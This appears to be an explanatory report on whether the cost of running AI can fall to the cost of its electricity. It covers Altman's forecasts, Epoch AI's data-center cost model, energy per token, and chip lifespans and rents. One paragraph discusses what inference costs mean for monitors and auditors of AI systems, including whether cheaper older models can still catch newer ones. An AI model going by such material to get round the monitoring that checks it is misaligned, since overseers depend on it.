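# Can the cost of running AI fall to the cost of electricity, and what would that mean for oversight?

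## What does "as cheap as electricity" mean?

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has argued since 2025 that artificial intelligence will one day cost little more than the electricity that runs it. He put this most plainly in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity."

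Altman expects his prediction to come true "as datacenter production gets automated". He describes humanoid robots that would mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, which would then build chip plants and data centers. A month earlier, he had told the US Senate that robots would make chips and network gear ever cheaper, but that an electron is an electron. If automation removes the cost of everything a data center contains, only the power bill remains. He also testified that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy". *AI Doesn't Need More Energy* (Luccioni, 2025) quotes this claim to dispute the assumption behind it, that progress in AI requires bigger models and ever more power.

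In March 2026, at an infrastructure conference in Washington hosted by the investment firm BlackRock, Altman extended the comparison from the cost of AI to the way companies would sell it. He said he sees a future in which people buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. A minute or two earlier he had said that OpenAI wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase that also appears near the end of the 2025 essay. The technology site Gizmodo made fun of the pairing in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. Taken literally, the two ambitions do conflict, because a company wouldn't meter something that wasn't worth the trouble of billing.

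Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, coined the phrase "too cheap to meter" in a 1954 speech to science writers, forecasting that "our children" would have electrical energy that cheap at home. Some defenders of nuclear power say Strauss meant fusion, but the historian Thomas Wellock, in *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this.

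Strauss's forecast failed because nuclear plants were expensive, even though their fuel was cheap. By the usual rule of thumb, fixed costs, mainly interest on construction loans, make up about two thirds of the cost of nuclear power. The president of the utility Cleveland Electric Illuminating dismissed Strauss's phrase as "a myth" because fuel made up so small a part of a customer's bill. Altman acknowledged to the BlackRock audience that the phrase "didn't quite work" for the energy industry. The history bears directly on his own forecast because a data center's electricity corresponds to the uranium, and its chips and buildings correspond to the reactor.

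### What the bill consists of

A developer first trains a model by running a very large number of chips for weeks or months on a mass of data. The result is what Altman described at the conference as a file of numbers. In inference, chips use that file to compute a response to somebody's question. The developer pays for training once per model and for inference at every use, so inference is the cost that resembles an electricity bill.

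Models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and sellers commonly charge by the token. During prefill, the model reads the whole input at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each new token. Output tokens generally cost more than input tokens. For example, DSHR's Blog (2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of fresh input and $3.48 per million tokens of output for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters and run it). At those prices, summarizing a 100,000-token document in 1,000 tokens costs about 18 cents, nearly all of it for reading the document.

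Whoever operates the chips has two sorts of expense. Capital cost is the money for the chips, the buildings and the equipment around them. Accountants spread it over the years in which those assets are useful, with interest, to get an annualized capital cost. Running cost is what it takes to keep everything working: electricity, staff, repairs. The cost of a token is then a division:

cost per token = (annualized capital cost + yearly running cost) ÷ tokens served in the year

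The capital cost must be paid whether or not any requests come in, so each token costs more when a data center is half idle. The electricity share is the fraction of the total cost that goes to electricity. For example, if chips, buildings and interest cost $10 for every $1 of electricity, and there are no other costs, the electricity share is one eleventh, or about 9 percent. Free electricity would then make each token only about 9 percent cheaper.

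The price users pay for AI can be higher or lower than what it costs the operator to run. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, sells an AI coding assistant under a plan in which a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the customer the same. In a statement quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, GitHub says that it absorbed much of the extra inference cost, that this arrangement is unsustainable, and that it will start billing by usage.

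The price of a task can also rise while the price of a token falls, if the task comes to use enough additional tokens. Altman told a livestream audience in June 2026 that a little over six years earlier, OpenAI's heaviest user had used about 100,000 tokens a month. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports a millionfold increase since then, which would be about 100 billion tokens a month. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full input price, the earlier user's month would cost 17 cents and the later one's $174,000. The same week, Altman conceded that token costs had begun to affect customers, as Morales reported in *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* (2026).

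Altman would rather not sell by the token. He discussed this in October 2026 on a podcast with John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026) labels that part of the conversation "Token pricing is fake". According to a Chinese digest of the interview, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), OpenAI had planned to drop token billing with its next generation of models and quote one price for a whole task. Customers objected because they did not trust a price they could not break down. They preferred to pay by the token, even if padded output made the total higher.

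### Three claims in one sentence

Altman's sentence contains three claims, and each could come true without the others. The first is that electricity becomes most of the cost of inference. The second is that any fixed level of ability becomes trivially cheap. The third is that prices fall to sellers' own costs.

Taken literally, the claim is about electricity's share of the cost of running AI. Calculating that share requires the operator's accounts, which show what the chips, data centers, interest and power cost and how many years the chips earn revenue. Falling token prices don't show whether the share has changed. If a new chip costs the same as the old one, draws the same power and serves ten times as many tokens, the cost per token falls by 90%, but electricity's share stays the same because capital and electricity costs per token fall in proportion. The share could also rise because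 power became more expensive and chips did not.

Even if electricity were the only cost of running AI, the cost per query would vary. Altman said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which costs a few thousandths of a cent at ordinary electricity prices. A query that keeps a model working for an hour uses far more. A query could also use far less, since some smaller models, as Luccioni points out, match larger ones with a fraction of the computing.

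There is strong evidence that the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls quickly. In *Three Observations*, a post from February 2025, Altman wrote that it falls about tenfold every 12 months. Lichtenberg (2025) reported that July, in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*, that it had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years running. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) tracked the price of models that reach a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found that it fell by a factor of 1,000 in three years. For a higher score, which no model had reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, the price fell by a factor of about 62 over a shorter period.

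The rates don't agree very well. Tenfold a year comes to about 18-fold in 15 months, yet Altman illustrated it in his post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, with a 150-fold fall in the price of a token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At the BlackRock event, he said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen a thousandfold in roughly 16 months, between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4. He introduced that figure by remarking that people cite whatever amazing statistic they like. All these figures come from sellers and investors, and a16z concedes that developers may have trained some models on the test. Still, the figures would have to be wrong by enormous factors for costs not to be falling.

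People do not keep buying the same level of ability, though. OpenAI spent about $10 million of computing on its 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In the interview that 虎嗅网 translated, Altman bets that within a year of the proof OpenAI could produce it again for a hundredth of that, or about $100,000. That would be cheap for a famous theorem, and it is a good example of the fixed-ability claim, but by then the $10 million will presumably go to a harder problem. Altman recalled in the same interview that only a few years ago it was difficult to get any real help by spending more than a dollar of computing on a single question.

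Whether prices fall to the seller's cost depends on competition and on how scarce chips are, and the evidence is mixed. The investor Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who puts the base cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of capacity and the revenue of OpenAI's rival Anthropic at up to $50 million per megawatt. In 2024, by Tunguz's figures, Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar it took in. So its prices went from well below cost to several times cost in about two years, even as prices for a given ability fell. Patel says the surplus pays for training, so if prices fell all the way to the cost of inference, developers would need another source of money for their next models.

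Open-weight models push prices down. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about a sixth as much as its closed American rivals, by the comparison that DSHR's Blog cites, though a low price does not reveal what DeepSeek itself spends. Scarcity pushes prices up. Altman told the BlackRock audience that without enough capacity "the price gets really high" and AI goes to rich people. In a later talk at Stanford, covered in 李's *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, he said the shortage of computing would in some sense last as long as AI keeps improving, because every fall in price brings more use. Even if prices fell to cost, users would be paying for chips, buildings and interest as well as power, so the price would come near that of electricity only if electricity already made up most of the cost.

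The cost of inference matters to people who oversee AI systems because their tools run on it too. A monitor is a model or classifier that checks what another AI system takes in, writes or does. When the monitor is a language model, it mostly reads, so its bill is largely for prefill. Automated auditors, which are models that deliberately examine a system or a sample of records, also use tokens, as do people who use AI to write scams or find software vulnerabilities. For all of them, the price of a fixed ability matters far more than electricity's share of the cost, since a cheap older model makes a good monitor only if it can still spot what a newer one is doing. The gap between cost and price also matters, because a developer monitoring its own models pays the cost while an outside auditor pays the price. A fixed stack of documents gets cheaper to read whenever inference does, but AI agents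 produce more as they get cheaper to run, so the total cost of monitoring them may not fall as much. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Altman's guess that by late 2028 data centers could hold more cognitive capacity than exists outside them, which would leave overseers with a great deal to check.

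## How much of the cost of running a model is electricity today?

Electricity is about 7 percent of the cost of running a large American data center for AI, based on a 2026 cost model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing, power and money going into AI. The model describes a hypothetical but typical data center. A large cloud company owns it, buys its power from the grid and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, cabinets that each hold 72 AI chips. The computing equipment can draw up to 1 gigawatt, about what a large nuclear reactor produces.

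The electricity bill is a short multiplication. Epoch assumes that the equipment draws, on average, 71 percent of its maximum. For every kilowatt-hour that reaches the equipment, the site uses another 0.14 on cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion, so the total is 1.14 times as large. Epoch's price, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, is an average of industrial rates that gives more weight to the states with the most data center projects. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to:

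1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.59 billion

Running costs total about $0.9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), which draws on Epoch's data, attributes about two thirds of that to energy and the rest to labor, maintenance, taxes and land. But the company must also spend about $38 billion before the data center serves its first request. Epoch has to convert that sum into a yearly cost to compare it with a yearly power bill.

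### Turning a purchase price into a yearly cost

Suppose a company spends $1 million on servers that last five years. The capital recovery factor gives the equal yearly payment that covers the $200,000 of value the servers lose each year and the interest on the money.

A payment of A dollars made one year from now is worth only A/(1+r) today, where r is the yearly interest rate. The same payment two years from now is worth A/(1+r)², and so on. The payments over n years must together be worth the purchase price P:

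P = A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)² + … + A/(1+r)ⁿ

Adding up the series and solving for A gives:

A = P × r(1+r)ⁿ / ((1+r)ⁿ − 1)

The fraction that multiplies P is the capital recovery factor. At 6.4 percent interest over five years, (1.064)⁵ is about 1.364, so the factor is 0.064 × 1.364 ÷ 0.364, or 0.24. The $1 million of servers therefore costs $240,000 a year, including about $40,000 of interest.

Epoch multiplies the price of servers and network equipment by 0.24 to get their yearly cost. Other combinations of interest rate and lifetime give the same factor, such as 10 percent and about five years and eight months. For the building and its cooling pipes, which last longer, Epoch uses 0.13, so a dollar spent on chips costs nearly twice as much per year as a dollar spent on the building.

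Epoch's total is $8.5 billion a year. A split of the $38 billion into about $24 billion for computing and network equipment and $14 billion for everything else reproduces it:

| | Up-front cost | Recovery factor | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | $24 billion | 0.24 | $5.8 billion | 68% |
| Building, substations, cabling, land | $14 billion | 0.13 | $1.8 billion | 21% |
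| Electricity | | | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Labor, maintenance, taxes, other | | | $0.3 billion | 4% |
| Total | $38 billion | | $8.5 billion | 100% |

Because the published totals are rounded, the split between the first two rows is uncertain by a few billion dollars of up-front cost. Epoch puts servers alone at 60 percent of the total, which leaves roughly $0.7 billion a year for the network.

Everything except electricity costs about $7.9 billion, 13 times as much as the electricity. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running the data center by only 7 percent. The $8.5 billion total also leaves out researchers, sales staff and other costs outside the data center, so electricity is an even smaller share of an AI developer's whole budget.

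### How much the share could move

The assumption that matters most is how long the chips stay useful. If the computing equipment lasts three years, Epoch's estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls to 4.5 percent. If it lasts seven years, the cost is about $7 billion and electricity's share is a little over 8 percent.

More expensive power raises electricity's share of the cost further. The brokerage Bernstein, whose estimates appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts the electricity bill for a gigawatt of capacity at about $1.3 billion a year, which is what a full gigawatt running day and night would cost at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Epoch's model, that bill would make electricity 14 percent of the total cost.

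Other estimates of the capital cost are higher than Epoch's $38 billion, but they are hard to compare because they measure gigawatts at different points. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a Brookings Institution paper, puts the cost of a 1 GW AI campus at about $41 billion. It counts all the power entering the site, whereas Epoch counts only the power of the computing equipment. By Epoch's measure, the campus would cost nearer $49 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power for the largest sites in its database, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

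Van Nieuwerburgh's worked example is a 200-megawatt campus with $5.6 billion of computing equipment, a $2.2 billion building and $0.4 billion of new power infrastructure. With Epoch's recovery factors, power price and running costs, electricity is a bit under 6 percent of the yearly cost. Substations and power lines could also be considered part of the price of electricity, whoever builds them. Counting the $0.4 billion as an electricity cost raises the share to between 8 and 9 percent, which is still too low to support the claim that intelligence costs about as much as the power it uses.

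A single rented chip gives a rough check on these estimates. According to van Berkel, a rack of 72 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.67 kilowatts per chip, including the supporting processors and switches. With 14 percent added for the building, and at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip uses about 16 cents of electricity per hour. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates the rack's electricity at $105,000 a year, or 17 cents per chip-hour.

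The same paper estimates that renting such a rack for a year, at cloud prices without a long-term commitment, costs more than the $4.5 million to install it plus the $190,000 to run it for the year. That is more than $7.40 an hour for each chip, of which electricity is barely 2 percent. But the rent includes a large profit that may not last as long as the chip. If the yearly cost is instead calculated as Epoch's factor of 0.24 times the installation cost, plus the running cost, it comes to about $1.27 million, of which electricity is about 8 percent.

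### Cheap power can still be scarce

AI companies often complain about power, even though it is only 7 percent of the cost, because they struggle to get enough of it soon enough. In Epoch's model, the buildings and equipment cost about $630 million a month whether or not they are running, so if a finished data center waits a month for its grid connection, the delay costs more than a year of electricity.

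*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of ways to power AI sites in the continental United States, finds that getting power sooner matters more than getting it at a lower unit cost. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch, Ostrovsky (2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which got a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Ostrovsky expects operators who can afford the chips to afford the power too.

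A site also has to secure more power than its chips are rated for. Epoch AI estimates that, at peak load, the rest of the server multiplies a chip's power by 1.53, other computing equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply the result by 1.4. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt therefore needs 2.44 kilowatts of capacity. The cost model uses 1.14 for cooling and electrical losses because the electricity bill depends on the average over the year, while the 1.4 applies at peak load.

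*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should judge inference by the energy it takes to make a token, puts the distinction into a formula:

tokens per second = the smaller of (computing speed ÷ computing per token) and (power ÷ energy per token), × utilization

When a site has spare chips but no spare power, only the energy used per token limits output, so halving it doubles the output. The saving is then worth far more than the price of the electricity. Epoch's data center uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours and costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, of which the power company gets 8 cents. A company short of power would therefore pay several times the going rate for more. Electricity's share of the cost would then rise because power was scarce, which is the opposite of the future Altman has in mind.

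### Energy per query

The $1.20 also lets us turn an energy figure into a rough cost. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which is about $0.00003 of electricity at Epoch's price, or roughly 35,000 queries to the dollar. The full cost of the data center time would be about $0.0004 per query, or about 2,500 queries to the dollar. This assumes that a query uses chips and power in the same proportion as the data center as a whole, and that Altman's figure covers cooling and other equipment. Altman didn't say how he got the figure, so the second assumption is a guess.

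*Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) compares Altman's figure with two others of about the same size, 0.24 watt-hours from Google and roughly 0.3 from Epoch for a typical query to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Only Google's comes with a detailed method. Google counted the energy used by the AI chips, the processors and memory that support them, the idle machines kept in reserve and the building's overhead, but not the energy used in training. Its figure is also the median for text prompts to its Gemini models, while Altman's is an average. A small number of very long requests could raise an average a good deal but would hardly move a median.

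Epoch has since published a higher figure. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. Part of the increase from 0.3 watt-hours presumably comes from the wider accounting, so it doesn't mean that chatbots have become half as efficient.

Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites a 2024 estimate of 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query, about ten times the newer figures. Even at that level, a query's electricity would cost about a fortieth of a cent.

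### Energy per token

None of these figures helps estimate the cost of a different kind of request, such as reading a long report or solving a hard math problem, so engineers measure joules per token. A joule is one watt for one second, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour. Joules per token can vary widely even for the same model on the same chip.

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured the energy used to run language models on two Nvidia data center chips, the H100 and the H200. In one test, a small model with about a billion parameters handled 16 requests at once on an H200, each with about 4,000 tokens of input. Increasing the output from 10 to 512 tokens per request cut the energy used per output token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but raised total energy use from 1,190 joules to 5,930.

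Their explanation is a simple equation:

energy of the batch = fixed energy + number of output tokens per request × energy per step

The two totals imply a fixed energy of about 1,100 joules, mostly for reading the input, and about 9.4 joules for each step of writing, shared among the 16 requests. In the short test, more than 90 percent of the energy was used before the model had written much. The longer answers use less energy per word only because they spread the energy for reading the input over more words.

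Serving requests together in a batch reduces the energy used per token because the requests share the work of fetching the model from memory, but the saving depends on the length of the input. In a test on a small model with 10 tokens of output, going from one request at a time to 16 cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.31 with 512 tokens of input, but by a factor of only 1.17 with 4,000. Short prompts leave much of the chip idle, so adding another uses almost no extra energy, whereas long prompts fill the chip, so each one adds about as much energy as it would use alone. A monitor that reads a long transcript and writes a one-line verdict may therefore save much less from batching than a chatbot does, although a test on such a small model is weak evidence about large ones.

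Larger models use more energy per token. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this from the arithmetic and memory traffic that a model requires, and fits it to measurements of 13 open-weight models on H100 chips. The formula's predictions were off by about 12 percent on average, with no adjustment for individual models. In the formula, the energy a model uses to read text grows with the square of its width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model), but only in proportion to its number of layers. A model twice as wide, with the same number of layers, therefore needs about four times the energy to read the same document.

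Better software can greatly reduce the electricity used per token. *Position* collects published results for models of about 65 billion parameters on the H100. A standard setup serving eight requests at once uses about 3.5 joules per token. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces this to about 1.2. A more compact way of storing what the model has already read, together with batches of 24, gives about 1.1. The measurements come from different teams with different workloads, so the threefold saving is only a rough guide. At Epoch's price, the electricity for a million tokens would cost about 8 cents at 3.5 joules per token and 2.5 cents at 1.1. If the joule figures cover only the chip, adding the rest of the server, the network and the building would roughly double both costs.

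As *Position* points out, such savings generally reduce the computing per token along with the energy, so they leave electricity's share of the cost roughly unchanged, as a faster chip does.

Running a model for one user at a time takes more electricity per token than sharing a chip among many users. Adolf divides the peak power of Apple's M5 Ultra desktop by its speed on a 27-billion-parameter model and gets about 15 joules per token for a single user. That is an upper limit, since average power is lower than peak and Apple ran the model without compressing it. Still, it is more than four times the standard figure for a data center chip running a model over twice the size.

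Energy use also rises when a model reasons, which means writing out intermediate steps before it answers. It rises faster than the number of steps because the model reads a stored record of all the preceding text each time it writes a token, and that record keeps growing. Accuracy improves too, but more slowly than energy use rises. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues tested a fourfold range of reasoning lengths and found that accuracy per joule was highest at an intermediate length and up to 3.14 times lower at other lengths. Vellaisamy and colleagues limited three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens of reasoning on math and science questions. The best limit for accuracy per joule varied with the model and the subject, and it was not necessarily the limit that produced the most right answers.

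### Agents

AI agents work through a task in many steps, and at each step an agent typically sends the model its instructions, the files it has opened and the history of what it has done so far. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite a median prompt of 68,000 tokens in agentic work, compared with about 1,000 or fewer in ordinary use. By their formula, one agentic request uses 13 times the energy of an ordinary one.

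Most of the input repeats from one step to the next, so operators save and reuse the results of reading it, which is called prefix caching. This cuts the energy used for reading by 93 percent. But the model must still use the saved results for every token it writes, and even with caching, a request takes 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one.

That is for a single request, and an agent may make hundreds. If an ordinary request takes Altman's 0.34 watt-hours, an agent that makes 100 cached requests uses about 160 watt-hours, roughly enough to boil a full 1.7-liter kettle. The electricity costs about 1.4 cents and the data center time about 20 cents. These numbers are good only to an order of magnitude, because they combine a figure that Altman never explained with a formula that leaves out batching and was fitted to models much smaller than the ones behind today's best agents.

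## How long does a chip have to earn back its price?

How long chips stay useful affects the cost of a data center far more than the price of power does. In Epoch AI's model, shortening the servers' life from seven years to three adds about $6 billion a year to that cost, ten times the annual electricity bill.

People who argue about a chip's life often mean different things. Physical life ends when the chip breaks. Accounting life is the number of years, chosen in advance by the owner, over which the purchase price is spread in the owner's books. Economic life ends when the chip earns less than it costs to keep running, or when a better chip could make more money in the same spot. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shut down its Titan supercomputer in 2019, after seven years. The machine could have kept running, but the money and maintenance did more good on its successor.

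### Do chips wear out?

The belief that AI chips burn out within three years goes back to one anonymous remark. Tom's Hardware reported that an architect at Google's parent company had said a data center GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual name for Nvidia's AI chips) would last one to two years at typical workloads, and three at most. The site couldn't verify the person's identity. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the quote to what looks like a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars to answer investors' questions, and notes that such services reward people for sounding sure.

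The measurements suggest that chips last longer. Goedecke cites a survival study of GPUs in the Titan supercomputer. In the best-cooled part of the machine, more than 95 percent lasted three years. There, more than 90 percent of the GPUs in the coolest positions lasted six years, as did more than 60 percent of those in the warmest.

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 855 days of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Among 848 chips of Nvidia's 2020 generation, six had memory errors too large for the chip to correct, and four ran out of the spare memory rows that replace faulty ones. The operators probably replaced those chips, and most of the trouble came during early testing. The low number of failures is encouraging, but it isn't a full replacement rate, because chips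 also fail in other ways. Delta's A100s, that generation's main AI chip, were also busy only about half the time, and the logs cover too short a period to tell how the chips hold up in year six.

According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), the GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work 85 to 94 percent of the time for five to six years, then lighter work for several more.

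Cloud companies report something similar. Google says its eight-year-old AI chips, which it designed itself, are running at full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft withdrew its cloud machines with three older Nvidia chips seven to nine years after Nvidia launched them. Many of those machines were in service for less time than that, since Microsoft will have bought them well after the launch. These companies also have an interest in showing that chips last. Still, their accounts agree with the supercomputer records, so wear is unlikely to be the main reason chips are retired in their first five or six years.

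Breakdowns cost money in the meantime. On Delta, the average GPU server was down for about seven minutes a day, and Cui and colleagues calculate that a much larger system would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover failures.

### The argument about the books

Suppose a company spends $24 billion on computing equipment, roughly what Epoch's gigawatt site needs. If it assumes the equipment will last six years, it reports a cost of $4 billion a year. If it assumes three years, it reports $8 billion a year. The company has spent the same money either way, but the six-year schedule makes its reported profits $4 billion a year higher for the first three years.

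Large cloud companies lengthened their depreciation schedules before the AI boom. Amazon went from three years to four in 2020, and by 2023 six years was common, according to theCUBE Research. However, Amazon depreciates its servers over five years, and Microsoft discloses only a range of two to six. The companies based these figures on ordinary servers, which can run websites and databases long after faster ones are available.

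Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies depreciate AI chips over too many years. He called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that these companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reported. Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, replied that the fears were overstated.

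The investor Chris Brightman makes a similar case with profit figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022. He told Fortune (2026) that an H100 made $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman accepts that the chips can physically run much longer, but he argues that each year's new chips do far more computing per watt and that companies short of power will want those instead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also seems to take the risk seriously. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that he said in late 2025 that Microsoft had begun to space out its purchases so that its chips don't all become obsolete at once.

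Resale prices partly support both sides. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running language models on discarded chips, collected second-hand prices from eBay. An A100 that cost $12,000 at its release in May 2020 sold for $1,900 in March 2026. A six-year depreciation schedule would have left about $330 of its value on the books by then, so six years was cautious for a chip bought at release. But Nvidia kept making A100s until 2024. A company that paid $12,000 for one in March 2023 would still have had $6,000 on its books, more than three times the resale price. Resale value depends on the age of the design, so a late buyer gets fewer good years from the chip. The previous flagship, the V100 of 2018, had fallen from $10,000 to $60.

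### Rents fell, then rose

Most customers rent AI chips by the hour, so rents more directly measure what an old chip can still earn. The H100 rented for about $4.70 an hour when it was new, and the rush to train models in 2023 pushed that above $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. By early 2024 the rent was about $2.85. By late 2025 a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), by the antitrust lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, came out when rents were near their low. Nvidia had argued that chips have long useful lives because each one first trains the best models, then serves demanding customers, and ends up on cheap bulk work. Kshirsagar answered that there were too few buyers of old chips to absorb what Nvidia sells, and that each new generation arrives before they have absorbed the last. He took the rents of 17 December 2025, $2.10 an hour for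 the H100 and $1.35 for the A100, as proof that owners were recovering little more than running costs. Once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, became plentiful, he expected H100s to be uneconomic at any rent in data centers short of power.

Rental prices for older chips rose in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. In early September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22 percent more than a month before. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough newer chips and settled for older ones. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, Stephen Balaban says that people who expected owners to throw chips out after five years have been "completely wrong". His company, Lambda, rents out GPUs, so he has an interest in that view,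 and MBI Deep Dives wonders whether it is giving his side too much credit.

Rental prices rose more steeply for newer chips than for the H100, and then prices began to fall in November. The table uses the rental index of Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, as reported by 정 and SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips. The peaks are calculated from the percentage falls that SpaceX资讯 gives.

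| Dollars per chip-hour | Early September 2026 | Autumn peak | 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 4.56 | about 7.80 | 6.53 |
| B200 | 6.75 | about 9.95 | 9.07 |
| B300 | no figure | about 14.30 | 10.87 |

SpaceX, which rents out AI data centers, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters in November from at least $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026), which summarizes a SemiAnalysis report to clients, says the new price is about what SpaceX charges Anthropic and Google for large orders. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were scarce, and most of that premium is now gone. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23 percent below the going rate.

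Musk replied that small deployments were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, and that SpaceX's average rent was rising (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises as Smaller Deployments Get Cheaper*, 2026). Parekh's newsletter post on the cuts, *AI* (2026), suggests that new US curbs on Chinese companies' access to chips may also free some capacity for American firms. By 28 November rents had partly recovered, with the H200 up 14.7 percent in a week and the B200 up 4.7 percent, though the B300 was still falling (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

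The H100 rented for $2.95 an hour that day, about 40 percent above Kshirsagar's figure from a year earlier. Comparisons like this are rough because measures of rent differ. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median of $3.53 for advertised rents and $2.74 for completed deals. But Brightman's fourth-year loss is hard to reconcile with any of these rents. SemiAnalysis had earlier estimated the full cost of an H100, mostly the purchase price, at about $1.53 an hour. At $2.95, an owner covers that by renting the chip out a little over half the time.

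Forecasting how long a chip will stay profitable therefore mostly means forecasting how scarce computing will be, and within three years the experts both overestimated and underestimated that scarcity. A six-year depreciation schedule set in 2023 looked reckless in late 2025 but prudent by September 2026.

### Why a paid-off chip still costs far more than its power

If electricity were ever going to set the price of computing, old chips should be the place to look, because their owners have already recovered the purchase price. The A100 is a good example. It draws up to 400 watts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). With Epoch's allowances for the rest of the server, other equipment, the building and average load, its electricity costs:

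0.4 kW × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.14 × 0.71 × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.05 an hour

In Epoch's model, the building, land, staff and upkeep add about 24 cents an hour for each kilowatt of computing equipment. For an A100 that is 17 cents, which brings the total with power to 22 cents. Small operators will pay more, because they often lease their space and spread their staff over fewer machines. A cautious round figure is 40 cents an hour, of which power is an eighth.

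An A100 rented for $1.35 an hour in December 2025. The 95 cents above running cost is scarcity rent, the extra income an asset earns because there aren't enough like it. Competition doesn't force owners to lower the price to the running cost, because nobody makes A100s any more and customers who want more computing than the old chips provide have to pay for new ones. An A100's owner can therefore charge almost as much as the same work would cost on a newer chip, whatever the A100 costs to run. Electricity is about 4 percent of what the customer pays, a smaller share than in Epoch's new data center.

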